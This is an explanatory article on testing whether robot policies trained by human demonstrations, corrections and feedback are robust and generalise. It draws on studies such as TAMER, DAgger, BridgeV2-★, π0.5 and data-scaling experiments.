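# Testing whether a human-trained robot's policy is robust and generalises beyond its training trajectories

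## What does a robot learn from a human trainer, and what would count as generalising?

Robot learning from human teachers is a branch of machine learning in which a person teaches a robot a task by demonstrating it, correcting the robot or judging its attempts. The person need not know how to program. Engineers use this approach when nobody can specify the behaviour in advance. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, give the example of a house-cleaning robot that has to load the dishwasher. Every kitchen has its own layout and rules, such as leaving out a particular knife because it would rust, so the household has to be able to teach the robot how to load its dishwasher.

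A human trainer teaches the robot a policy, a rule that maps its sensor readings, and any instruction, to its next action. Chernova and Thomaz call the ability to generalise across states critical because no teacher can demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation the robot might meet.

### Policies, trajectories and four kinds of training signal

One run of a task produces a trajectory: an observation, an action, the next observation, the next action, and so on to the end. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product,

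p(o₀) × π(a₀|o₀) × p(o₁|o₀,a₀) × π(a₁|o₁) × p(o₂|o₁,a₁) × …

where p(o₀) is the chance of a given starting observation, each π term is the chance that the policy picks a given action, and each later p term is the chance that the world responds in a given way. The policy appears at every step, so a different policy will face different observations even from the same start.

Many current policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Researchers make a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) dates the term to Google's RT-2 in 2023 and reports that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters. A typical VLA for handling objects takes in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs a "chunk" of the next several actions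 at once. Smaller policies that learn a single task are still common.

A household robot might have to pick up a dirty mug from the counter and set it upside down on the top rack of the dishwasher. A person can teach it to do this in four ways.

In a demonstration, a person steers the robot arm through the whole task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the observation and the action at each step. The simplest way to use the recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the person's action from the observation. Demonstrations contain a lot of information but take a lot of work to collect, and Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that fitting a general-purpose model to a new task usually takes hundreds of them.

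A correction starts with the robot acting on its own. For example, the gripper closes beside a mug's handle. The person takes over, backs the arm off, grasps the mug properly and hands control back. The recorded correction contains the right action from a position that a clean demonstration would not include.

With evaluative feedback the person only watches, and presses one button for good and another for bad. This works even for someone who could not steer the arm. (TAMER, an influential method from 2009, trains a model to predict those button presses and picks the action with the highest prediction.)

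A preference label requires even less from the trainer, who watches two attempts and says which was better, perhaps because the robot put the mug down more gently. Each answer carries little information, as Bıyık points out, so the robot may need many rounds. Engineers often fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, to the answers and train the policy to score well on it.

Real systems mix these signals. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, trained a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then ran it on specific tasks, labelled each run's outcome and had experts take over during some runs. The resulting policy folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

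### Success probability, and three claims it can support

A run of the mug task succeeds if the mug is on the rack before time runs out. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's success probability as the probability of reaching a successful state before step H, where H is the time limit. This number means little until the tester specifies the range of starting situations, because the same policy can have a success probability of 0.9 over one range and 0.1 over another. For the mug task, the range covers which mugs are used, where they sit on the counter, which kitchen they are in and how it is lit. Testers estimate the success probability by running rollouts from the chosen range and calculating the fraction that succeed.

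Chernova and Thomaz use the case of an autonomous helicopter learning aerobatics to explain why an evaluation should count successes rather than correct actions. It is easy to see whether a manoeuvre succeeded, but nobody can list the correct control input for every instant. The same holds for an arm reaching for a mug, since many slightly different paths work.

A success rate can support three claims of very different strength, depending on the range of situations tested. The weakest is repetition, which means that the policy puts the training mug on the rack from the starting positions the trainer used. Robustness means that performance holds when conditions change but the task stays the same, for instance in evening light, with a spoon lying against the mug, or after a knock to the arm. Generalisation means success on objects, places, instructions or tasks absent from the training data,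 such as a wine glass or a neighbour's dishwasher.

A policy that reliably repeats what it was trained to do may still not be robust or generalise. Even a robust policy may not generalise, because it could work in any light in one kitchen and fail in the kitchen next door. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) makes a related distinction between capability, which a good demonstration can establish, and reliability under the open-ended variation of everyday use. Policies can generalise across places, as Kadam and Parsa show with π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that carried out long cleaning jobs in homes absent from its training data. For any particular policy, the open questions are how often it succeeds in new places and how much those places can differ from the ones in its training data.

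### Why good scores on recorded data do not settle the matter

A tester can do a simple check of a policy without running the robot. The tester keeps some demonstrations out of training, feeds their recorded observations to the policy, and measures how far the policy's actions are from the person's. In most of machine learning, a held-out score like this is the standard way to choose between models.

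*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested how well a policy's error on held-out demonstrations predicts its success on a real robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, scored 82 saved versions on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared the scores with 930 rollouts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest held-out error, which used a method called Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 rollouts. The rollouts were close to a test of repetition, because the arm and task were the same as in the demonstrations and the main known change was dimmer room light.

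The arm never left its rest position in 96% of that policy's rollouts. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the person moved the arm in every demonstration.

Some of the mismatch between error and success is an artefact, because Cowling scored different policies over different numbers of future steps. One pair, SmolVLA and π0.5, can be compared fairly because both are VLAs scored over 50 steps. After training on 200 demonstrations, they had almost equal held-out errors (4.98 and 5.11) but succeeded in 38% and 73% of rollouts. Within each kind of policy, lower error went with higher success, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well.

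The held-out score is still a reasonable check that a policy has learned something from its data. Among the SmolVLA rollouts in which the arm started, lower error correlated strongly with success (rank correlation −0.81). Results from one task on one arm are not enough to show how large the mismatch between held-out error and success is in general, but Cowling also cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which the version with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best one.

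### How a policy's own mistakes take it off the map

The arm that never starts is one case of a wider problem with testing on held-out demonstrations. These demonstrations contain states that a competent person reached, so they may omit states that a running policy reaches through its own mistakes.

If a policy errs on 1 step in 100 and the errors are independent, the chance of 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one error. A 30-second run at 30 actions per second has 900 steps, and almost every run of that length contains an error.

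An error doesn't always ruin a run. For example, the gripper can drift a few millimetres and still close on the mug. If errors have no after-effects, a 100-step run contains one wrong step on average. But an error can also put the robot in a state that the trainer never visited, where the policy has no training data and errs more often. In the extreme case, every step after the first error is also wrong, and the average rises to about 37 wrong steps.

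Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, turned this into a general bound. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's error rate on states that the expert visits. Then

total cost of the policy ≤ total cost of the expert + T²ε.

The chance that the policy departs from the expert's behaviour at some point in the run is at most Tε, and a departure adds at most T to the run's cost, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 100 units, which is the maximum cost of a run, so a 1% error rate on recorded states guarantees nothing about the run's cost. The bound grows with the square of T, so it gets worse quickly as tasks get longer. In the extreme case above, with 1 error in 1,000 steps, a 100-step run has about 5 wrong steps on average and a 200-step run has about 19.

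This is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems really do behave this badly, but many do not. They also proposed the best-known remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which collects training data in the states that the policy itself reaches:

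1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, retrain on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies a better bound, with an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected data, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. This bound grows in proportion to T, provided that u stays small.

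Those terms depend on three assumptions. First, an expert must be able to name the right action in states the robot reaches by mistake, which is awkward when a person has to judge an arm's motion frame by frame. Second, some policy of the chosen type must be able to fit all the data, or ε stays high. Third, mistakes must be recoverable. If the mug slips and the expert could regrasp it within a few steps, u is small, but if it shatters, u can be as large as the rest of the run, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behaviour cloning's.

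Robot builders have eased the labelling problem by letting the person decide when to step in. Amin and colleagues use this variant, called human-gated DAgger, for their corrections. In both the original and this variant, the new data come from wherever the training runs took place. DAgger adds data about states around the trainer's path in the trainer's kitchen, but its guarantee does not extend to a different kitchen.

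Practice has also changed since 2010. Lazzati and colleagues observe that nearly every large robot policy of recent years outputs chunks of actions, and their experiments confirm that chunking reduces compounding error. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, when the robot's physical dynamics are stable enough, a policy with long enough chunks accumulates only limited error however long it runs. The T² bound is therefore a poor forecast for a modern policy, but it does explain why a robot can still fail when its policy has low error on recorded data.

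### The task in the trainer's head and the signal the robot receives

The trainer wants clean, unbroken mugs on the rack, but the learning algorithm receives only joint positions, button presses or choices between videos. Every kind of signal can misrepresent what the trainer wants, including the expert's actions, which we have so far treated as correct by definition.

Cowling's motionless arm is an example from demonstrations. The recordings began before the demonstrator had started to move, so they opened with a stretch in which the correct prediction was to stay still. Cowling cut those stretches out and retrained. Success went from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Nobody had meant to teach the robot to wait, and the waiting was in the data all the same. (A policy that relies on an irrelevant feature of this sort has learned what researchers call a shortcut.)

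Button presses are more ambiguous. "Good" might mean that this action was right, that it will lead somewhere useful, or that it was better than what the robot usually does. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sorts learning algorithms by which of these meanings they assume. It reports an experiment with artificial feedback in which an algorithm's success in settling on a good policy depended critically on whether its assumption was right. Trainers also differ in what their silence means. It is mild criticism from those who mostly reward and ignore mistakes, but approval from those who mostly punish.

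Corrections lose information in a different way. Bıyık notes that many methods treat every intervention as the same fixed penalty. The robot then receives the same penalty whether a person grabs its arm because the mug is about to fall or nudges the arm towards a better spot on the rack.

### One success rate, several possible causes

Suppose the mug robot succeeds in 5 of 10 rollouts in a new kitchen. The failures may come from the learning method, too little data, or the feedback itself, and the success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

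All of these causes appear in Cowling's experiments on a single task. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in the random numbers used in training, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. The learning method caused that variation. ACT, another of the four kinds of policy, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts when trained on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 when trained on 100, so its early failures came from too little data. The idle stretches at the start of the recordings were a fault in the signal. Cowling could tell these causes apart only by changing one thing at a time and recording how each rollout failed.

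Published comparisons often don't allow this. Kadam and Parsa complain that new model designs usually arrive together with new data and new training schedules, which makes it hard to credit an improvement to any one of them. The trainer's contribution is even easier to overlook. Chernova and Thomaz ask researchers to report at least how many demonstrations and corrections the teacher gave, and where possible how good and how consistent the demonstrations were. They also observe that designers of a learning algorithm become expert demonstrators for it, so a success rate from their own laboratory may partly measure their skill as teachers.

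## Can a robot trained by reward and punishment act well where its trainer never guided it?

A trainer who presses "good" and "bad" can only judge what the robot does while they watch. In other situations, the policy's behaviour depends on how the learning method extends those judgements. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed an early method of this kind of teaching, and two of their studies from 2013 are small enough to show why a policy passes or fails. In one, a person taught five behaviours to a real robot called Nexi. In the other, volunteers taught a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares, and Knox and Stone then tested the robot in situations outside its usual route.

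### How TAMER turns button presses into a policy

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe TAMER, the method behind both studies. It has three parts.

**Credit assignment.** People need at least a fifth of a second to react, so by the time a press arrives the robot may be doing something else. TAMER therefore divides each press among the last few steps. A step's share is the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

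share = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the step ended to the time since it began,

where f is an assumed distribution of reaction delays. Suppose any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, and the robot switched from driving forward to turning left half a second before the press. The turn accounts for delays of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and gets half the credit. The forward drive gets the other half.

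A standard regression algorithm then fits a reward model, R̂(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. Knox and Stone want an algorithm that generalises to unseen states. TAMER has no other way to apply its training to new situations.

The robot chooses greedily, taking the action with the highest predicted feedback in each state without looking further ahead. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences. For example, a trainer who presses "bad" as a gripper swings towards a glass is judging the crash that is about to happen. The reward model can get the size of the feedback wrong as long as it ranks the actions as the trainer would.

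In the 2009 study, nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game, it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning programs in the comparison cleared five or fewer. Tetris boards rarely repeat, so the reward model must have generalised to some extent. It did this by comparing features of the board before and after each move.

### Five behaviours, one trainer

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes the training of Nexi, a wheeled social robot at the MIT Media Lab. Cameras tracked the robot and an object that the trainer could move. The policy took two inputs, the object's distance and its angle from the robot, and chose among four actions: turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1.

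| Behaviour | What Nexi should do | Minutes of active training | Minutes in whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop just short | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn to face the opposite direction | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is near its front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
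| Magnetic control | Move away from the object if it is close behind, otherwise stay still | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The same program learned all five behaviours, as the study set out to show. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the trainer saw differed from what the robot recorded. Nexi took a moment to start moving after it selected an action, so feedback could be applied to the wrong action. Knox and colleagues made each action last long enough for the trainer to target it. More often, the object left the cameras' range and the robot went on using its last known position. The trainer, unaware of this, judged actions by where the object actually was, while the policy relied on the old position. An audible alarm fixed this problem.

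"Go to" was the first behaviour the trainer taught successfully. Before teaching the other four, the trainer gained the alarm, half a day of practice and a better teaching strategy, so the training times are weak evidence of which behaviours are hard to learn.

With the object somewhere new, Nexi would in effect do what the trainer had approved of in similar positions. For each action, the reward model found the most similar positions in its records, averaged their feedback and shrank the result towards zero as the distance to them grew. This method should work well where one action is right over a wide area, and badly near a boundary that the trainer did not mark out. For example, "go to" and "keep conversational distance" differ mainly when the object is within about two feet of the robot. A tester who never put the object that close might not be able to tell which of the two the robot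 had learned.

Knox and colleagues report no success rate for held-out positions, and Knox was the only trainer. They map the predicted feedback for positions all around the robot but give no count of rollouts to check those predictions against. Such a check would have taken little effort, because the remote already had a button that switched learning off. A tester could have put the object in 20 positions far from any in the records and counted how often Nexi did the right thing.

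### Why praise can keep a robot from its goal

Greedy choice makes a lot of work for the trainer, who has to convey the right action for every part of the task. A robot that plans ahead could need less guidance, because a reward for reaching the goal also makes the steps leading to it more valuable. Such a robot maximises a sum over future steps,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where each r is the predicted feedback for one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. TAMER corresponds to γ = 0, where only the next step counts. The shortest route through Knox and Stone's maze takes 19 moves. Seen from the start, a reward on the last move keeps 83% of its value if γ is 0.99, 15% if γ is 0.9 and 0.2% if γ is 0.7.

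Programmers who write the reward themselves rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), noticed that every earlier project with human trainers had discounted the future more heavily than this. (One project did use 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away lost 87% of its value.) They suspected the reason was how people use praise. In data from two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive than negative feedback, including eight whose Tetris players could not clear ten lines a game.

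Praise becomes a problem when a robot can collect it in a loop. Imagine a trainer who presses "good" for each step towards the goal and does nothing when the robot steps away. One square short of the goal, the robot can step in, collect 1 and end the run. It can also step back for 0, forward for 1, back again for 0 and so on, which is worth

γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

At γ = 0.5 the loop is worth 0.67, so the robot steps into the goal. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 4.7, and at 0.99 about 50. At γ = 1 the sum is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal could exceed it. Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits.

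Knox and Stone found positive circuits in practice too. In the maze, 42 people trained robots with different discount factors, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one positive circuit. Success fell as the discount factor, γ, rose. They also took 19 reward models from people who had successfully taught a simulated car to climb a hill, and computed new policies from them with higher discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 gave the worst possible performance, even though the car collected more predicted praise than at γ = 0.

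*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments in which people trained a virtual animal. Their feedback fitted a model of people commenting on actions better than a model of people handing out rewards for the learner to maximise. Adding up those comments as if they were rewards is therefore a mistake by the algorithm's designer, and the trainers were not necessarily careless. The surplus of praise also appears with real robot arms. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people judge recorded runs, half of them failures. Positive presses still outnumbered negative ones, by an average ratio of 1.71 for a robot with a plain face and 2.65 for one with a cute face, although the difference between the faces could be due to chance.

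Knox and Stone's remedy was to continue the task after the robot reaches the goal. The program puts the robot back at the start, where it can earn more praise. In the example above, walking the full route repeatedly earns 1 on almost every step, while stepping back and forth earns 1 on every second step, so the robot now earns more by walking the route.

### Two tests that training success could not predict

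With that change in place, Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), trained robots with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, keeps TAMER's credit assignment and regression but replaces the greedy choice with planning. It gives every square s a value V(s) and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of [R̂(s, a) + γV(s′)],

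where s′ is the square that action a leads to. The robot then takes the action with the highest total in the brackets. Knox and Stone supplied the map of the maze, so the algorithm knew where each move led and had to learn only what the trainer wanted.

Knox and Stone recruited trainers online, assigned each one a discount factor at random and asked them to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible. After exclusions, 107 trainers remained. They counted training as fully successful if the robot reached the goal five times within 300 steps. By that measure, 14 of 20 trainers succeeded at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. No two discount factors differed significantly at the 5% level, but with groups this small, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

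Knox and Stone then tested only the robots whose training had fully succeeded. In one test, they started each robot from each of ten squares off the best path and gave it 100 steps to reach the goal. At a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots succeeded from all ten squares, and success was generally lower at smaller discount factors.

The other test blocked the best path two squares below the goal, so the robot had to find a detour. The researchers set the predicted feedback for moving into the blocked square to zero, since no trainer had judged that move. Nine of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 reached the goal, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9, 1 of 12 at 1, and none below 0.9. The difference between 9 of 19 and 1 of 14 is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02).

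Success in training hid these differences because every training run began on the same square of the same maze. Suppose one reward model gives +1 for each move along the best path and −1 for any other move, while another gives +1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. With enough planning, both produce the same 19 moves from the start, so counting arrivals can't distinguish them. Their behaviour differs once the path is blocked, because the first model provides no useful guidance beyond the obstacle, while the second still makes a detour to the goal worthwhile. A dishwasher-loading robot faces the same situation when somebody leaves a chair across its usual route to the rack.

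Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, a longer account of these experiments, take both tests as evidence that robots with high discount factors learn about the goal itself. The detour test is much better evidence than the test with ten starting squares. A robot with a map and a high discount factor can reach the goal from an unfamiliar square by walking back to the path where its trainer praised it, without having learned anything about the goal. That would also explain why 18 of 19 robots passed the starting-square test and only 9 passed the detour test.

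Even the detour result may not carry over to a physical robot. VI-TAMER updates the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impossible for an arm with a continuous range of joint positions. When Knox and Stone switched to a planner that mostly updates squares near the robot, the median number of steps the robot took to first reach the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise again caused the problem, because it raises the value of the squares the robot already knows and so keeps it near them. In 2014 they advised using low discount factors in applications and leaving high ones to research.

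### Separating planning from experience

Knox and Stone admit a confound in the test with ten starting squares. Robots with different discount factors move differently during training, so those at 0.99 may have spent more time on the test squares and received more feedback there. Direct guidance would then partly explain their success. The detour test has a similar weakness, since some robots may have explored the alternative route more than others.

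Replaying the training logs would remove this confound. A tester would fit a single reward model to the log of moves and button presses from one session, then compute a policy from that model with each of the five discount factors. All five policies would be based on the same experience of the test squares, so any difference between them would come from the discount factor. The tester would also delete all feedback credited to the test squares before fitting the model, so that those squares were unguided. Some guidance could still reach them because this reward model spreads feedback slightly between neighbouring squares, so the tester should report how much feedback the neighbouring squares received.

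Replay has its own drawback, since trainers adapt to the robot they are training. One trainer at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key had any effect. The tester should therefore replay logs from all five groups with each of the five discount factors, for a total of 25 combinations. If success depends on the discount factor used in planning, regardless of which group the log came from, planning is the cause. If it depends on the group, the cause is either the feedback or where the robot went during training.

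The replay should also include the unsuccessful sessions. Knox and Stone assigned trainers at random but then compared only the successful sessions, which were 83% of the group at γ = 0.99 and 52% at γ = 1. The trainers left in the two groups may therefore have differed in skill.

### What came after TAMER

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two later methods. Deep TAMER uses deep neural networks to learn from images after short feedback sessions. COACH treats a button press as a judgement of whether an action was better than the policy's usual behaviour. This fits evidence that people's feedback depends on the robot's current policy.

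Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) later gave a reason why greedy choice works so well. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* studies preference labels under the assumption that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available. On that scale, the best action in every state scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so no loop can have a positive total and the robot only has to pick the highest score. But a model fitted to real data has errors, and if some scores rise above zero, a planner that adds them up can go in circles again.

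When people train physical robots with evaluative feedback, they now usually combine it with other signals, as Physical Intelligence did for its laundry-folding policy. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) presents TAMER as an early example of learning from evaluative feedback and reports promising results from combining this feedback with corrections.

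## What makes a test environment new to the policy?

In Knox and Stone's maze, a tester could list the squares where the trainer had given feedback and start the robot on the others. A kitchen has too many possible situations to list, so to build a held-out test there, the tester has to choose which feature of the situation to hold out and then check that feature against the training data. For the mug-loading robot, there are at least eight features to choose from.

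| Feature to hold out | A test of the mug robot | Training data that would make the test familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A mug with a square handle | Another square-handled mug |
| Position | The mug at the far edge of the counter | Any object picked up from that spot |
| Room | A neighbour's kitchen | Data from another robot in that kitchen |
| Camera | A camera mounted 10 cm higher | Data from robots with cameras at that height |
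| Wording | "Load the cup" | The same phrase in another task's data |
| Skill | Hang the mug on a hook | Demonstrations of hanging up a ladle |
| Whole task | Wipe the counter | The same task under another name |
| Robot | An arm with a different gripper | Data from other arms with that gripper |

Readers learn very little from the label "unseen" unless the tester also describes the training data. A tester could truthfully call a blue mug unseen both for a robot trained on one white mug and for a robot trained on 200 other mugs, 30 of them blue. The blue mug differs from everything in the first robot's data, but testing the second robot with it is close to repeating the training.

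In practice, it can be hard to say whether a task is new to the policy. For example, in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) had a robot put a carrot on a plate in a replica of a sink from Bridge V2, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Bridge V2 contains that instruction for that sink, but with a different, similar-looking carrot and a plate of another colour. No demonstration starts with the carrot and plate in the test positions, but some start with other objects in similar places.

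Gao and colleagues therefore measured novelty against a base task instead of the whole training set. They recorded demonstrations of the base task in the test scene, added them to the training data, and then changed one feature of the scene or the instruction at a time.

### The ★-Gen taxonomy

Gao and colleagues' taxonomy, ★-Gen, classifies changes to a task by what they alter. A task consists of a range of starting situations, an instruction and a rule for judging success. A change is visual if it alters the images the robot receives at the start, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A change can meet one, two or all three conditions, which gives seven categories. Gao and colleagues divide these categories into 22 narrower axes, and acknowledge that another researcher might reasonably draw them differently.

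The category of a change depends on the base task. Suppose a carrot and an apple lie on the table and the new instruction is "pick up the orange object". If the base task was to pick up the carrot, the change is only semantic, because the arm makes the same movement as before. If the base task was to pick up the apple, the change is also behavioural.

Gao and colleagues used the taxonomy to build a real-robot benchmark called BridgeV2-★. They tested three VLAs: OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0. Each had trained on Bridge V2 plus 10 demonstrations of each of two base tasks (put the carrot on the plate, put the knife on the plate) and 50 of each of two others (flip the pot upright, put the plate in the sink). The main comparison covered the base tasks and 55 variations, with five runs per policy on each, for 885 runs in all. With further experiments on how to design VLAs, the study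 came to more than 1,600 runs over 13 axes. Adding up the results of the three policies in the main comparison gives these totals:

| What changed | Category | Example | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base tasks) | None | Put carrot on plate | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Colour of a task object | Visual | An orange plate | 31 of 45 (69%) |
| Surroundings that affect movement | Visual + behavioural | A lower sink table | 37 of 60 (62%) |
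| Look of the scene | Visual | Corn and a salt shaker in view | 69 of 120 (58%) |
| Object position | Visual + behavioural | The carrot farther away | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Phrasing | Semantic | "Lift carrot and place on plate" | 28 of 60 (47%) |
| Destination | Semantic + behavioural | "Put carrot in sink" | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Object described by colour | Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" | 14 of 60 (23%) |
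| Object size or shape | Visual + behavioural | A baby carrot | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Object described by location | Semantic | "The object that is in the sink" | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| Object replaced | All three | A ball instead of the carrot | 11 of 60 (18%) |
| Outside knowledge or spelling | Semantic | An object the colour of a basketball | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Camera viewpoint | Visual | The camera moved | 8 of 60 (13%) |
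| Action | Semantic + behavioural | "Rotate knife clockwise" | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Success averaged 38% across the 55 variations. The weakest axes were new actions, new camera viewpoints and instructions that required outside knowledge. Results varied widely within some axes. All nine successes on the outside-knowledge axis came from an instruction that misspelled "knife" as "knif". When the instruction required a fact, such as the colour of a basketball or which object can boil water, the policies failed all 30 runs. On the viewpoint axis, π0 put the knife on the plate in all five runs with the camera moved, while the other combinations of policy and task succeeded in 3 of 55 runs.

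Results also depended on the base task. Rephrased instructions worked in 25 of 30 runs on the carrot and knife tasks but in only 3 of 30 on the pot and plate tasks. Earlier training on Bridge V2 may explain this, because a released version of OpenVLA could already do the carrot and knife tasks fairly often without new demonstrations, but rarely flipped the pot and never moved the plate. Policies may cope better with changes to a task when their earlier training included similar tasks.

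Training on more robot data improved performance on several axes, but not on those where it was worst. Gao and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA on much more data, from over 20 other kinds of robot, and it still failed all ten runs with the camera moved.

BridgeV2-★ has no purely behavioural tests, because changes such as a heavier carrot barely affect the movement these tasks require. It also tests the robot at only one sink, so it doesn't measure how a policy would perform in another kitchen.

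### Homes absent from the training data

*π0.5* (2025) reports some of the strongest evidence on generalisation to new homes. The model's developers collected about 400 hours of training data from mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. They then tested the policy in three other real homes, and in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were also new to it. The policy had to put dishes in a sink, put an item in a drawer, put laundry in a basket and make a bed. All four tasks were in the training data, but the places and the particular objects were new.

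The policy completed tasks in all three real homes, but its scores are shares of the available points, not success rates. In the dishes task, for example, the robot earns one point for each of four dishes it picks up and another for each one it puts in the sink. A robot that picked up all four but put none in the sink would score 50%.

The developers also trained versions of the policy on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in the same mock rooms. Average scores generally rose with the number of locations, even though each version was trained on the same number of distinct samples.

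A control model trained on data from the test homes scored about the same as the version trained on 104 other locations.

Comparing the policy with a control trained in the test room separates the room's difficulty from its unfamiliarity. Suppose a policy scores 60% in a new kitchen. The drawers there may be stiff, which would make the task harder for any policy, or the policy may perform worse in unfamiliar surroundings. If a control trained in that kitchen scores 90%, unfamiliarity lowered the policy's score by 30 points, but if the control also scores 60%, unfamiliarity had no effect. High scores need a control too, since they might only mean that the room was easy.

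Familiarity with a room isn't enough. Two more models were trained only on mobile-robot data, without the data from other robots and the web. One used data from the test homes and the other used data from the 104 locations. Both scored significantly worse than the full models.

The result has two limits. The developers ran the control only in mock rooms, with 10 runs per task, which is too few to rule out a modest gap. The location counts also cover only data from the mobile robots. Every version in the series had first trained on data from other robots, including stationary arms in a variety of homes, so the "3-location" version had learned from more than three homes.

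A test with new objects raises a similar problem. The developers laid out five objects and told the robot to move one of them. As the number of training locations grew, performance improved faster on objects from familiar categories than on objects from new ones, which included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Removing the web data from training made the policy significantly worse at the new categories. The developers suspect that the web data had taught the model about such objects. If so, the categories were new only in the sense that the robot had not handled them in training.

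### How performance grows with rooms and objects

*π0.5* varied only the number of places, while *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) separately varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts. The tasks included pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

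The team trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 environments and tested each in eight new ones. It did the same with objects, and then with pairs in which each environment had its own object. In every case the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law,

1 − score = β × N^α,

where N is the number of training environments, objects or pairs, β is a constant, and α is a negative number that sets how fast the shortfall shrinks. For the mouse task, the policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, and the team predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. These figures imply that each doubling of the number of pairs removes roughly 30% of the remaining shortfall.

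Extra demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and four objects in each, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations in total, although the team had more than 6,400. The team advised visiting as many environments as possible, using one object in each and recording about 50 demonstrations there. Policies trained on 32 of these environment-object pairs succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of runs across four tasks, in new environments with new objects.

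The team describes these policies as able to work in any new environment, but eight test environments are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Success rates also varied between those environments, with a standard deviation of 10 to 19 percentage points depending on the task. The prediction for 1,191 pairs is untested. It comes from a curve fitted to six points, on the assumption that enough variety would eventually remove every failure.

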